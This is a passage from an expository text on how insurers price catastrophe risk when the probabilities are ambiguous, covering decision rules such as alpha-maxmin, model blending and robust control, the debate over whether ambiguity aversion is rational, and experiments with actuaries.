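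Dietz and Walker's version has a further factor that depends on the insurer's existing business, and they comment that the load rises with the ambiguity of that business. But they also assume that a model that is pessimistic about one contract is equally pessimistic about all the others, so the factor always equals 1. Unlike the risk load, this ambiguity load therefore does not shrink when the insurer has a large portfolio. They note that the assumption suits natural disasters and terrorism better than some other risks. If the worst model for a new contract were the best one for the existing business, the contract could reduce the insurer's total ambiguity.

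The derivation averages the models' losses instead of their probabilities of ruin. The formula therefore gives no load at an α of 0.5, even though an ambiguity-neutral insurer needs extra capital when its customers share one unknown probability. For moderate values of α, the formula's load is probably too low.

### Fifteen models of Florida hurricanes

Dietz and Niehörster tried the α rule on real models by pricing wind cover for about 5 million homes in Florida. They used 15 models of how often hurricanes form, some of which simulate the physics of the atmosphere while others are statistical. They fed each one's hurricane rates into the same simplified damage model and got 15 curves showing the probability of losses above any given amount. They assumed that the insurer must survive a 1-in-200-year loss, pays 10 percent for capital, and has no other business.

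| Method | Premium for the whole portfolio |
|---|---|
| Most optimistic single model | $8.8 billion |
| α = 0.5 | $11.3 billion |
| α = 1 | $13.6 billion |
| Most pessimistic single model | $16.3 billion |

At an α of 0.5, the premium covers a $3.8 billion expected loss, averaged over the 15 models, and the $7.5 billion cost of holding $75 billion of capital, so it is three times the expected loss. At an α of 1, the insurer must hold about $98 billion, which raises the premium by 20 percent, to about 3.5 times the expected loss. Most of the gap between the premium and the expected loss therefore comes from the size of the possible disaster, and only $2.3 billion comes from the change in the insurer's attitude to ambiguity.

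The most cautious insurer still charges $2.7 billion less than it would if it fully believed the most pessimistic model. Both calculations use the same capital, so the difference comes from the expected loss, which is about $6.5 billion under that model and $3.8 billion on average.

The price depends heavily on the most pessimistic model, an outlier that predicts hurricanes from sea surface temperatures in part of the Atlantic. Without it, the premium at an α of 0.5 falls from $11.3 billion to $10.07 billion. Removing most of the other models makes little difference. But an insurer can't save effort by using only the two extreme models, because their average overstates the expected loss. The model with the smallest 1-in-200-year loss has quite a high average loss.

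Requiring the insurer to survive a 1-in-500-year loss raises all the premiums. With this requirement, the price at an α of 1 is 4.5 times the expected loss and 16 percent higher than at an α of 0.5.

The other case is a set of 3,000 low-income homes on the Caribbean island of Dominica. It uses a single hurricane model, and the ambiguity is about how well the houses would withstand the wind. Six different assumptions about their construction give premiums from $469,580 to about $1.4 million. At an α of 0.5, the premium is $934,322, about five times the expected loss of $184,516. At 1, it is 43 percent higher. Ambiguity matters more here than in Florida because one assumption, that the houses have no protection at all, gives far larger losses than the others. An engineer's inspection could remove much of that uncertainty and might cost less than paying the higher premium every year.

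### Blending models into one

Many insurers avoid the question of attitude to ambiguity by blending their models into one. *Frequency blending* averages the probabilities that the models give to the same loss. If one model gives a 1 percent chance of losing more than $50 billion and another gives 3 percent, the blended chance is 2 percent. *Severity blending* averages the losses that the models give at the same probability. If two models give 1-in-200-year losses of $60 billion and $100 billion, the blended loss is $80 billion.

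Severity blending is easy, but the insurer can no longer trace a loss back to particular storms in the models' simulations. That makes it hard to add up what one storm would cost the insurer across all its policies. Insurers use both methods anyway.

Frequency blending and severity blending give the same answer only if the models agree or if their probabilities fall at the same rate as losses grow. In the running example, frequency blending requires capital for 28 claims, and severity blending for only 18. The pessimistic model's chance of exceeding a given number of claims falls steeply, from 44 percent at 18 claims to about 0.3 percent at 30. Averaging the losses hides the 44 percent chance of exceeding 18 claims, which averaging the probabilities takes into account. In the Florida case, the pessimistic models' probabilities fell more slowly, and frequency blending gave the lower reserve.

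With equal weights on the 15 Florida models, frequency blending gives a premium of about $9.8 billion and severity blending about $10.5 billion. Both are below the $11.3 billion that an insurer charges at an α of 0.5. The insurer would have to multiply the frequency-blended price by 1.15 and the severity-blended price by 1.08 to reach that figure. For Dominica, the multipliers are 1.3 and 1.09. Dietz and Niehörster conclude that blending can imply low aversion to ambiguity, and possibly a liking for it.

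The conclusion is too strong for frequency blending. An insurer that averages the models' probabilities, using weights it believes in, is ambiguity-neutral. Its price looks low only compared with an α of 0.5, which is a neutral benchmark only if the models are symmetric, and neither set of models is symmetric. In the Dominica case, frequency blending matches the benchmark only if the insurer gives a weight above 69 percent to the worst assumption, that the houses have no protection. Few people would call an insurer neutral if it gave that much weight to the worst of six possibilities.

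Severity blending can lead an insurer to price as if it welcomed ambiguity. In the running example, it gives a price of $1,180 when the probability is ambiguous, $10 less than when the probability is known to be 1 percent.

### What value should α have?

Dietz and Niehörster know of no direct evidence about the values of α that insurers use. They suggest that an insurer calculate the premiums for several values and decide which it finds reasonable, and that a cautious insurer consider values between 0.5 and 1.

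Competition might push insurers towards lower values of α. *Agent-based Modeling and Simulation of Ambiguity in Catastrophe Insurance Markets* (Bi, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) simulates 50 years of a market in which six insurers could use an α of 0, 0.5 or 1. When all of them used 1, they had the highest premiums and the most capital. None of them failed at that value in a version where insurers shared each risk, as at Lloyd's of London. When insurers could choose α each year to increase their profits, premiums were lower than at a fixed 0.5 or 1. Small insurers chose lower values than large ones, and insurers usually raised α after a catastrophe.

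The simulation is better evidence about competition than about safety. Its insurers' models appear to range from the true probability of a catastrophe down to a tenth of it. If so, an insurer with an α of 1 would use the true probability and any other insurer would underestimate the risk, so it is not surprising that the cautious insurers survived.

### Three other rules

The α rule is one of several that economists have developed for decisions under ambiguity. The oldest of the three below, *maxmin expected utility*, comes from a 1989 paper by Gilboa and Schmeidler. The decision maker judges each option by the model under which it looks worst:

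**value = lowest expected utility under any model in the set**

An insurer that applied this to the whole price, and not only to its capital, would have to charge enough to cover its expected costs even under the most pessimistic model. In the running example, that means a price of $2,100, based on an expected loss of $1,800 and capital for 30 claims. With an α of 1, the price is only $1,300, because the expected loss is still an average. Dietz and Walker used the equivalent of an α of 1 in a 2012 working paper, and later added α to allow for less cautious insurers. *Optimal robust comonotonic risk sharing under operational constraints* (2026) applies maxmin to a catastrophe programme with three possible models of the loss. Under this rule, the first unit of loss-bearing capacity from the government is worth 0.050, which is 1.86 times its nominal value of 0.027. The paper calls the difference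 an ambiguity premium. It suggests that public support is worth most to insurers that distrust their models.

The *smooth ambiguity model* of Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005) uses all the models and how likely each one is. The decision maker works out the expected utility under each model, transforms it with a function φ (phi), and averages the results:

**value = average over the models of φ(expected utility under that model)**

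If φ is a straight line, the decision maker is ambiguity-neutral. If φ is concave, meaning that it curves downwards, bad models count for more than good ones. As an illustration, take φ(x) = −e^(−ax), where a larger a means more aversion, and an insurer that values money at face value. Leaving aside the cost of capital, the lowest acceptable price for the whole group is:

**price = (1/a) × ln(average over the models of e^(a × expected loss))**

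In the running example, the expected loss for the group is $0.2 million or $1.8 million with equal chances. The price per policy is $1,032 if *a* is 0.1 per million dollars, $1,291 if *a* is 1, and $1,731 if *a* is 10. As *a* grows, the price approaches the maxmin figure of $1,800. If the insurer gives the pessimistic model only a 1-in-10 chance, the expected loss falls to $360 per policy and the price at an *a* of 1 falls to $533, but the maxmin price stays at $1,800. The drawback is that the insurer must choose a whole function as well as weights for the models. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (2026) also criticises the method because it is hard to see how attitudes to risk and to ambiguity interact.

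*Robust control*, which Hansen and Sargent brought from engineering into economics, starts from a single reference model, P, that the insurer only partly trusts. The insurer imagines an opponent who can replace P with any other distribution, Q, but pays a penalty that grows with the distance between them:

**value = lowest, over every Q, of [expected profit under Q + k × D(Q, P)]**

D is *relative entropy*, a measure of how different Q is from P, and k measures how far the insurer trusts P. For a single policy with a 1 percent chance of a $100,000 loss, if k is $100,000, the probability of loss is about 2.7 percent under the worst Q, and the price before capital costs is $1,704. If k is $50,000, the probability is about 6.9 percent and the price is $3,097. As k becomes very large, the price approaches $1,000. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* also describes variational preferences, a family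 of rules in which the penalty can take other forms. With no penalty, the rule becomes maxmin.

*Robust Investment-Driven Insurance Pricing and Liquidity Management* (Chen, Dhaene and colleagues, 2026) models a competitive market of such insurers. Distrust of their models generally increases prices, and it leads insurers to raise new capital before their reserves run out. Loads can still become negative. When reserves are plentiful and investments tend to do well in years when claims are high, insurers may accept an expected loss on their policies to hedge their investments. An insurer that charges a low price has therefore not necessarily ignored ambiguity.

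Robust control is useful when an insurer has one good model and worries that it is slightly wrong. It is less suitable for a new risk, because an insurer with no loss history may have no reference model. If the insurer has a model but it gives an event zero probability, the penalty for considering that event is infinite, so the event can never affect the price.

### Which models should count?

Bradley objects that rules of this kind leave out the most important decision, how wide a set of models to use. Economists have paid little attention to this decision and have not settled whether the width should depend on the evidence or on the insurer's attitude. If the insurer includes every model that might be right, the range will be so wide that a cautious rule gives a price nobody will pay. If it includes only models above some level of reliability, or within some distance of the best one, it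 has to choose a cut-off, which can easily be arbitrary.

Averaging the models does not solve the problem either. Bradley argues that it makes sense only for models with similar structures, which many catastrophe models do not have. Insurers often weight models by how well they would have predicted past events, but rare disasters provide too few events to tell good models from bad ones. Insurers can also score the models in so many ways that they could justify almost any reasonable answer. Different modelling firms still arrive at different averages.

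His own proposal replaces the single set with a series of nested ones. The smallest contains only the best-supported distributions and gives a precise estimate, but the insurer can have little confidence in it. Each larger set gives a vaguer estimate that deserves more confidence. For instance, scientists might have low confidence that the chance of a flood is exactly 25 percent but medium confidence that it is between 20 and 30 percent.

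Scientists should decide how much confidence each set deserves, and the insurer decides how much it needs. That depends on how cautious it is and on what is at stake. A small trial of a new policy might need only low confidence, while a contract that could bankrupt the company would need a high level. Once the insurer has chosen a level, it takes the smallest set that provides it and holds enough capital to meet the survival constraint under every model in that set. It then calculates a price under each model and charges at least the highest:

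**premium ≥ highest value of (expected loss + risk load) under any model in the chosen set**

The table applies this to the running example, with ranges chosen for illustration.

| Confidence required | Yearly probability of a claim | Claims covered | Price before expenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 percent | 19 | $1,190 |
| Medium | 0.5 to 1.5 percent | 26 | $1,760 |
| High | 0.2 to 1.8 percent | 30 | $2,100 |

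These loads are much larger than those from Dietz and Walker's rule, because the pessimistic model affects the expected loss as well as the capital. With high confidence, the price is the same as under maxmin. Bradley adds a reason for using a narrower set when less is at stake.

More research can lower the price even if it does not change the best estimate. Evidence that a probability is between 0.8 and 1.2 percent would let an insurer reach high confidence with a much smaller set of probabilities. The quality of the evidence also affects which risks an insurer should take on. Bradley imagines an insurer that can cover either hurricanes or earthquakes, with the same best estimate for each but much better evidence about hurricanes. If the market price is the same, it should cover hurricanes first. But as its hurricane business grows, earthquakes become more attractive because they spread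 its risk.

Differences in caution also give insurers a reason to trade with reinsurers. In another of Bradley's examples, an insurer that considers three models needs an extra $7 million of capital to reduce its yearly chance of ruin from 5 to 0.2 percent. A reinsurer that relies on only one of those models would need $5 million. At a 10 percent cost of capital, the two companies can share a saving of $200,000 a year. The gain is real only if the reinsurer's model is sound, because a reinsurer that has ignored the worse possibilities is taking on a risk without being paid for it.

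Bradley's rule still requires someone to judge how to draw the nested sets and how much confidence each contract needs. The method is most practical for hurricanes and earthquakes, where scientists can compare many models. For a risk with no models, the insurer would have to build the sets from experts' opinions. The hardest part to agree on would be the edges of the widest set, which largely determine the price.

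Even a wide set of models may leave out the right one. Dietz and Niehörster accept that an insurer may have good reason to use a rough multiplier as well if it suspects that losses could exceed those in its most pessimistic model. They would keep the multiplier for that purpose only, and use an explicit rule for disagreement among the models the insurer already has.

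## Is aversion to unknown probabilities rational?

Economists still disagree about whether this aversion is rational, and the answer may differ for a person and a company. A person who prefers known odds can defend the preference, though it leads to some odd behaviour when one decision follows another. That defence is weaker for an insurer whose shareholders own many other companies. The preference does not seem to come from poor arithmetic, because in an experiment actuaries showed as much of it on average as students did.

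### The sure-thing principle

The main argument against ambiguity aversion comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, whose book *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) set out rules for consistent choice under uncertainty. Anyone who follows these rules acts as if every event had a definite probability. Most people's choices in Ellsberg's urn problem break one of the rules, the *sure-thing principle*. It holds that if two options give the same result when some event happens, that result should not affect the choice between them.

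Ellsberg's urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Bet I pays $100 on red, and bet II pays $100 on black. Bets III and IV are the same two bets, except that each also pays $100 on yellow. Under the sure-thing principle, yellow should not affect either choice because it pays the same within each pair. Anyone who prefers I to II should therefore prefer III to IV, but most people prefer IV.

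Binmore (2017) compares the sure-thing principle in Savage's system to the parallel postulate in Euclid's geometry, as the part that has always attracted the most scrutiny. Ellsberg's defence was that the result on yellow does matter, because it changes how much the player knows. Adding the prize makes the chance of winning known for the bet on black and unknown for the bet on red, so a player who cares about knowing the odds has a reason to treat the two pairs differently. The dispute is over whether anyone should care about that, and appealing to the principle to settle it assumes the answer.

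One test counts a choice as rational if the person does not regret it after seeing the problem analyzed, without learning anything new about the world. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) adopt this test from Gilboa and Schmeidler in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*. They contrast such choices with the common error of judging an event to be less likely than one part of it, which embarrasses most people once they understand it.

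Ellsberg wrote that some sophisticated people reconsidered their choices in light of the axioms and kept them, including Savage when Ellsberg last tested him. In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), Slovic and Tversky gave students written arguments for and against the axiom, and most of those who had violated it continued to do so. This is reasonable evidence that the preference for known probabilities survives reflection on a single choice. Al-Najjar and Weinstein reply that people should also reflect on what the preference commits them to when they make several choices in a row.

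### Raiffa's coin

Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist, raised another objection in a 1961 comment on Ellsberg's paper. Suppose an urn holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions, and a player wins $100 by guessing the colour of the next ball. The player can toss a fair coin and guess red on heads and black on tails. If the urn holds 20 red balls, the chance of winning is half of 20 percent plus half of 80 percent, which is 50 percent. The same is true for any other mixture. The player therefore has no reason to pay extra for an urn with 50 balls of each colour.

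Raiffa also applied the coin to the three-colour urn. One package gives the player bet I on heads and bet IV on tails, and the other gives bet II on heads and bet III on tails. Someone who prefers I to II and IV to III should prefer the first package, because it is better whichever way the coin lands. But whatever colour is drawn, each package pays $100 on exactly one side of the coin. Both therefore offer an even chance of $100, and the player has no reason to prefer either.

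A defender of ambiguity aversion can agree that the packages are equally good but reject the step before that. Bets II and III are each ambiguous, but they hedge each other. If the urn holds B black balls, II wins with chance B/90 and III with chance (90 − B)/90. These chances always average one half, so two bets that are unattractive separately can be fine together. On this view, people who dislike ambiguity should want to use the coin as a hedge.

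The hedge also depends on the player following the result of the coin toss. Before the toss, the plan has a known 50 percent chance of winning. If the coin lands on tails, the player is left with a bet on black whose chance of winning is unknown, which is what they wanted to avoid. A player who then refuses the bet gives up the benefit of the coin toss.

Raiffa's coin is much less use to an insurer, because it works only for someone who can take either side of a bet on the same terms. Insurers sell protection against a loss, but their customers don't sell it to them. Suppose an insurer tosses a coin, sells a policy for $1,190 if it lands heads, and buys an identical policy from another company at the same price if it lands tails. This removes the ambiguity, but only because the insurer's average profit is zero whatever the probability of a loss.

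An insurer can occasionally cover both sides of a risk. Suppose two companies are suing each other over a patent, one of them must lose, and each wants $10 million of cover against losing. An insurer that sells to both will pay exactly one claim. If it charges each company $5.5 million, it will keep $1 million before expenses without knowing anything about the merits of the case. But few new risks come in such pairs. For example, nobody buys insurance against a satellite reaching orbit safely. For most insurers, the closest thing to Raiffa's coin is a portfolio of many risks whose unknown probabilities are unrelated. Holding many risks doesn't help much if one unknown probability affects most of them.

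### Sunk costs and changes of plan

Al-Najjar and Weinstein argued in 2009 that ambiguity aversion looks sensible in a single choice but leads to absurd behaviour over a sequence of choices. Their examples are easiest to follow with a player who uses the maxmin rule, which values each bet at its average payoff under the worst possible mixture. This player can therefore value a bet on red at $33.33, a bet on black at nothing and a bet on black or yellow at $66.67.

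In the first example, the player can pay a fee that adds a $100 prize if the ball is yellow. The player then learns whether it is yellow and, if it isn't, chooses between a $100 bet on red and a $100 bet on black. If the fee is $30, the best plan is to pay it and bet on black, because the player will then win on black or yellow, which is worth $66.67 minus $30, or $36.67. Betting on red without paying the fee is worth $33.33. If the fee is $40, paying it and betting on black is worth only $26.67, so the player doesn't pay and bets on red.

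Now suppose the ball is not yellow. A player who follows the plan bets on black after paying the fee and on red otherwise, even though the two bets and the information are the same in both cases. The fee is a *sunk cost*, which economists teach students to ignore.

A player could instead abandon the plan, but this can be worse. Suppose the player holds bet III, which wins on red or yellow, and pays $1 to exchange it for bet IV, which wins on black or yellow. They then learn whether the ball is yellow. If it isn't, the chance of black is somewhere from 0 to 2/3 and the chance of red is somewhere from 1/3 to 1, so the player pays another $1 to switch from black to red. The player ends up with $98 if the ball is red and $99 if it is yellow, and loses $2 if it is black. Keeping bet III would have paid $100 on red or yellow and nothing on black, so the player does worse in every case.

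In *Two out of three ain't bad*, a 2009 reply, Siniscalchi agrees that such unplanned switching is irrational. He argues that a rational player will foresee the change of mind and plan for it.

### Refusing free information

That solution leads to Al-Najjar and Weinstein's other main example. Suppose the player can choose between bets III and IV now, or first find out for free whether the ball is yellow. If it is, both bets pay $100.

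| Choice | What the player will do | Value under the worst mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Decline the information | Take bet IV and win on black or yellow | $66.67 |
| Accept the information | Bet on red if the ball isn't yellow, so win on red or yellow | $33.33 |

The player would prefer to bet on black after hearing that the ball isn't yellow, but knows that they won't, because the worst mixture then gives black no chance. So the player declines the information and would pay up to $33.33 to avoid hearing it. An ambiguity-neutral player who thinks black and yellow equally likely would not care whether they heard it.

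The information is harmful because it makes the odds vaguer. The chance of red is exactly 1/3 beforehand, but afterwards it could be anything from 1/3 to 1, depending on how many of the other balls are black.

Siniscalchi denies that this player dislikes information. Accepting it means losing the ability to hold to a plan, and in this example the plan is worth more than the information. If the player could accept the information and still commit to a plan, it could never hurt them, because they could plan to ignore it.

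He makes the point with a second version, in which the player can win only by naming the right colour group. Without knowing whether the ball is yellow, the player can bet on red and yellow together, or on black alone. With that information, they can bet on yellow if the ball is yellow and on black if it isn't, which wins on 60 of the 90 balls. If the player can commit to that plan, the information raises the game's value from $33.33 to $66.67. A player who can't commit will switch from black to red when the ball isn't yellow. The value then stays at $33.33, so the information neither helps nor harms them.

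As Siniscalchi's title suggests, an economist can have any two of three things: freedom to describe any attitude to ambiguity, players who decide only on the basis of what can still happen and so ignore sunk costs, and players who carry out their plans. Siniscalchi gives up the third. Hanany and Klibanoff give up the second, and let players stick to their plans as in the sunk-cost example. Siniscalchi has misgivings about this too, though he thinks the example itself is weak, because their approach is meant to let the past matter. Epstein and Schneider restrict the first, which has been the most popular choice in applied work. In the urn example, that would mean treating the chance of red as uncertain from the start, even though everyone knows there are 30 red balls.

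Al-Najjar and Weinstein accept that people may sensibly restrain their future selves, as smokers do when they throw away their cigarettes. But they argue that people cannot reason their way out of an addiction, whereas they can change how they handle uncertainty if they dislike the results. Siniscalchi replies that players have already had the chance to change. If they still prefer red after the announcement, that is what they want, and critics who object are expressing their own taste.

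Siniscalchi's reply shows that ambiguity aversion can be consistent and does not require a dislike of information in itself. But the player still gives up something of value that an ambiguity-neutral player would keep. An insurer may give up less, because it has better ways to commit than a person does. It can sign a three-year contract at a fixed price or write underwriting rules that its staff must follow whatever they learn later. But an insurer that refused a free study of a risk would have trouble explaining the refusal to its board, so it would probably fail the test of embarrassment that Al-Najjar and Weinstein propose.

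### Beliefs without evidence

All these arguments assume that the alternative to ambiguity aversion is a definite probability that the player has some reason to believe. In *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009) question this assumption. They argue that without information, any choice of probability is arbitrary, and that it is more rational to admit that one lacks the information to choose than to pretend otherwise. So it may be more rational for someone without evidence to break Savage's axioms than to follow them.

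Savage's axioms only require beliefs to be consistent, and consistent beliefs can be foolish. An insurer that is certain a product can't fail, and attributes every claim to fraud, could satisfy all the axioms. Gilboa and colleagues therefore want rationality to be a compromise between consistency and justification, which they compare to the compromises people make in moral dilemmas.

They also find the axioms less convincing when the decision maker has to construct the list of possible outcomes. With an urn, the list is the colours. For a new product, an analyst might define a possible state of the world by the result of each action the company could take. Ten possible actions with three possible results each give 3^10, or 59,049, states. The axioms then require consistent preferences between bets on those states, even though almost none of those bets will ever be offered.

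The difficulty with the argument is that an insurer must either quote a price or refuse to. If it quotes $2,000 for $100,000 of cover, it is acting as if the probability of a loss, plus any margin, comes to no more than 2 percent. Refusing to name a probability does not make this price less arbitrary, and under the maxmin rule the insurer still has to make an arbitrary choice about how wide a range of probabilities to use. The argument is a good reason to report a range and to distrust precise estimates, but a weaker reason to price at the pessimistic end of the range.

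### Weight of evidence

Another defence starts from John Maynard Keynes's distinction, in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), between the probability of a claim and the *weight* of the evidence behind it. New evidence may raise or lower the probability, but it always adds weight. Two claims can therefore have the same probability but deserve different amounts of confidence.

Suppose one product has produced 100 claims in 10,000 policy-years, so its estimated yearly probability is 1 percent. For a second product, an insurer thinks 0.2 and 1.8 percent are equally likely, which also averages 1 percent. If one new policy for each product then has a claim, the estimate for the first rises only to 1.01 percent. The estimate for the second rises to 1.64 percent, because a claim is nine times as likely if the higher figure is right.

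An ambiguity-neutral insurer can accept all this and still hold that the price of a single small policy should depend only on the current estimate, not on how much that estimate will move. It might prefer the second product. At a price of $1,190 for $100,000 of cover, the insurer makes an average of $190 per policy in the first year on either product, before capital costs. After a year with 1,000 customers, it will almost certainly know which probability is right for the second product, since it would expect 2 claims at the lower figure and 18 at the higher. It can then withdraw if the risk is high and continue if it is low, when each policy earns an average of $990. Its average profit in the second year is therefore $495 per policy originally sold, compared with $190 for the well-understood product. Uncertainty can thus be valuable to an insurer that can learn from its claims and withdraw,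 although competition would reduce this advantage if rivals learned just as quickly.

The economist Brian Hill argues in *Confidence and Decision* (2013) and later work that people should need more confidence in a belief before they rely on it for an important decision than for a minor one. A person might reasonably act on a guess about tomorrow's rain when choosing a coat, but not when scheduling a rocket launch. Bradley builds his pricing rule on this idea. He argues that catastrophe insurers should not have full confidence in any single probability distribution, because they cannot tell from the data which causes are relevant or exactly how they work. He also reports that decision theorists widely agree it is reasonable to prefer actions whose consequences scientists understand better.

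This defence avoids some of the objections to a fixed dislike of ambiguity, because the insurer's caution depends on the stakes and the evidence. But it does not prove that confidence should affect the price separately from the probability. Keynes was unsure how the weight of evidence should affect decisions. Some of the caution that seems right for a very large contract also needs no special rule for ambiguity, because an insurer has to hold more capital when its customers share an unknown probability.

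### From a person to a company

Most of these arguments concern one person making choices for themselves. Dietz and Walker point out that theorists usually justify rules like theirs for an individual or a social planner, and leave open whether a company would be rational to follow them. Binmore asks more generally why rationality axioms that work well for one kind of agent should hold for all others without further evidence.

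The main difference for a company with many shareholders is that they can spread their money across companies. In the running example, the yearly probability of a $100,000 loss is equally likely to be 0.2 or 1.8 percent. If an investor owns 1 percent of each of 100 insurers, and each insurer has 1,000 such policies, the investor's share of claims averages $1 million a year. The table shows how much that share varies.

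| What the insurers know | Standard deviation of the investor's share of claims |
|---|---|
| Every probability is 1 percent | about $31,000 |
| Each insurer has its own unknown probability | about $86,000 |
| All the insurers share one unknown probability | about $800,000 |

When the unknown probabilities are unrelated, an insurer that adds a large ambiguity load protects its shareholders from uncertainty they have already mostly diversified away, and it loses customers to cheaper rivals. When all insurers face the same unknown, as they would if they all relied on the same wrong hurricane model, diversification within the industry does not help. Shareholders who dislike ambiguity could then reasonably want to be paid for bearing it, and a company acting for them should charge the load.

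The maxmin rule ignores this distinction if the insurer's set of models allows every probability to be high at once. An insurer following the rule would then price all 100 portfolios at 1.8 percent, even if they were unrelated. If each probability were independently as likely to be high as low, all 100 being high would be as unlikely as a coin landing on heads 100 times in a row. A defender could say that the insurer has no right to assume equal chances or independence. But the rule still seems a poor guide for a company that insures many unrelated things, because the company would give up a lot of profitable business to guard against all of them being bad.

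Unlike the shareholders, a homeowner usually has one insurer for the house and can't spread the risk that it fails to pay. This is a good reason for regulators to limit the chance of insolvency, and perhaps to want that limit to hold under pessimistic models as well as average ones. It supports extra caution about capital, which is where Dietz and Walker put the ambiguity load, but not a higher expected loss in the price, which would charge customers more without necessarily making their claims safer.

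Gilboa and colleagues' demand for justification also fits companies quite well. An insurer has to explain its prices to regulators, auditors and reinsurers, and "we had no evidence, so we chose 1 percent" is an awkward explanation to give. However, routinely adding 25 percent is no easier to justify.

### What actuaries do with unknown odds

Earlier experiments suggested that ambiguity aversion might be an error in calculating probabilities. In 2007, Yoram Halevy reported that people who correctly combined the two stages of a lottery with known odds were almost always neutral to ambiguity. If the aversion were simply such an error, people who work with probabilities should show less of it. The insurance surveys couldn't test Halevy's finding, since they used hypothetical prices and included no two-stage lotteries.

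Aydogan, Berger and colleagues, in *Three Layers of Uncertainty* (2023), ran an experiment with 84 actuaries and other risk professionals at the International Congress of Actuaries in Berlin in June 2018. The participants had worked in insurance and finance for 13 years on average. Each chose red or black as the winning colour and bet on a card from a deck. A correct guess won €200, and the researchers paid one participant in ten for one of their choices. The researchers ran the same experiment with 125 students at Bocconi University in Milan, with a €20 prize, and paid all of them.

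For each deck, participants chose repeatedly between the bet and a guaranteed amount of money, which rose with each choice. The amount at which they switched to the money shows roughly what the bet was worth to them. One deck was half red and half black. The others came from piles of decks or had an unknown mixture, but participants chose which colour to bet on, so they had no reason to think their chance of winning was anything other than 50 percent.

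In *Unraveling Ambiguity Aversion*, Aydogan, Berger and Bosetti (2023) used the results to study what drives the aversion. The table gives the average discount relative to the half-and-half deck. For example, someone who valued that deck at €100 and another at €81 discounted the other by 19 percent.

| Deck | Actuaries | Students |
|---|---|---|
| All red or all black, with equal chances | −0.7% | 1.0% |
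| 25 or 75 percent red, with equal chances | 2.3% | 13.6% |
| All red or all black, with unknown chances | 12.1% | 13.0% |
| 25 or 75 percent red, with unknown chances | 10.6% | 18.1% |
| 100 cards in an unknown mixture | 19.0% | 19.1% |

The actuaries disliked the unknown mixture as much as the students did. The students also disliked the more complicated deck with known odds, but the actuaries discounted it by only 2.3 percent, a difference that could be due to chance after correcting for multiple comparisons.

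Among actuaries, the best predictor of the discount on the unknown mixture was dislike of unknown chances in the simplest pair of decks, the ones that were all red or all black. Each extra percentage point of that dislike went with an extra 0.74 points of discount, compared with 0.43 for students. Dislike of complexity predicted the discount for students but not for actuaries. Of the 35 actuaries who were not neutral to ambiguity, 15 handled the two-stage lotteries with known odds correctly, so for many of them ambiguity aversion can't be a failure to multiply probabilities. Aydogan and colleagues conclude that economists may reasonably use models of ambiguity aversion to give advice as well as to describe behaviour.

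In *Three Layers of Uncertainty*, the choices of about 55 percent of the actuaries fit ordinary expected utility, compared with 20 percent of students. About 28 percent of the actuaries distinguished unknown from known chances and combined the stages correctly, and another 17 percent reacted to the two-stage presentation. If the neutral majority had no discount at all, the other actuaries must have had an average discount of roughly 40 percent for the overall average to be 19 percent. Training may therefore make many people neutral without reducing the aversion of the rest. However, if the researchers scaled up the list of certain amounts along with the prize, the amounts rose in steps of €20, which is coarse enough that some actuaries with a modest dislike of ambiguity would have looked neutral.

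This matters for prices. If half the actuaries in a market are neutral and customers can compare quotes, the averse ones may sell little.

Participants also disliked the possibility that the models they knew about were all wrong. In one version, at least half of the decks in the pile were of the two described types, and the rest could be anything. Actuaries gave up about 13 percent of the expected payoff to have known chances instead of this version, compared with 10.5 percent for students. Students gave up about 8.4 percent to know the chances of the two types, and about 5.3 percent more to be sure that there were only two.

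Al-Najjar and Weinstein explain Ellsberg's results differently. They argue that people avoid bets with unknown odds because this rule works well in ordinary life, where whoever offers such a bet may know more about the odds than the other side or be able to change them. An insurer has this problem when its customers know more about their risks than it does. In this experiment, though, participants chose their own colour, a colleague who had left the room prepared the decks, and anyone could inspect them afterwards, so nobody could have rigged the bets against the participants. They could also have chosen a colour at random, which would have worked as Raiffa's coin. The aversion that remained was either a genuine preference or a habit that people kept following, and we can't tell which from this experiment.

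The results apply to insurance only indirectly. All the bets were for gains at about even odds, while insurers mostly worry about losses at odds of 1 in 100 or less. Aydogan and colleagues note that people often prefer ambiguity when the chance of winning is low. The participants were also betting for themselves, with at most €200 at stake.

### Feeling competent and being watched

Other findings suggest that part of the aversion depends on who is deciding and who is watching. Chip Heath and Amos Tversky, in *Preference and Belief* (1991), asked people to estimate their chances of being right on various questions, then offered them a choice between betting on their own judgement and betting on a lottery with the same chance of winning. People who felt knowledgeable about a subject such as football or politics preferred to bet on their judgement, and would pay extra to do it. When they felt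 ignorant, they preferred the lottery. Pure ambiguity aversion can't explain this, because a person's own judgement about a football match is always vaguer than the odds of a lottery. Heath and Tversky suggested that people expect credit for winning a bet on something they know about, and blame for losing one on something they don't.

If insurers behave in this way, they will charge too much for risks that feel unfamiliar and too little for those they think they understand. Florida's insurers may have underpriced hurricane cover before Hurricane Andrew for this reason. They had sold it for decades based on an unusually quiet record, although their mistake doesn't prove that they felt confident. An underwriter's confidence is a sensible basis for a price only if it reflects real knowledge.

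Curley, Yates and Abrams found that scrutiny made people avoid ambiguity more, and found less support for several other psychological explanations they tested. In *Causes of Ambiguity Aversion* (2008), Trautmann, Vieider and Wakker removed that scrutiny in one version of their experiment. The prizes were two DVDs, and only the participants knew which one they preferred, so nobody else could tell whether they had won. Ambiguity aversion disappeared in this version but appeared as usual when the researchers knew the preference.

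Such a clean result from a small laboratory study should be treated with caution, but it is hard to reconcile with a deep preference for known odds. Many people in an insurance company see how an underwriter's decision turns out, so fear of blame could account for a large part of the ambiguity load there. An insurer could find out how much by asking some underwriters to quote anonymously and comparing their prices with those of colleagues who must sign their quotes for the same risk.

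## How should experts' probability distributions be elicited and combined?

An insurer with no claims data has to ask people who understand the risk. In the best-tested procedures, each expert privately gives a range as well as a best guess, the experts question each other's reasons, and then they give their estimates again. How the insurer combines the estimates can matter more than how it collects them. If three experts put the yearly chance of a loss at 0.01, 1 and 20 percent, the arithmetic mean is 7 percent and the geometric mean, also commonly used, is about 0.6 percent.

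### Judgement in place of data

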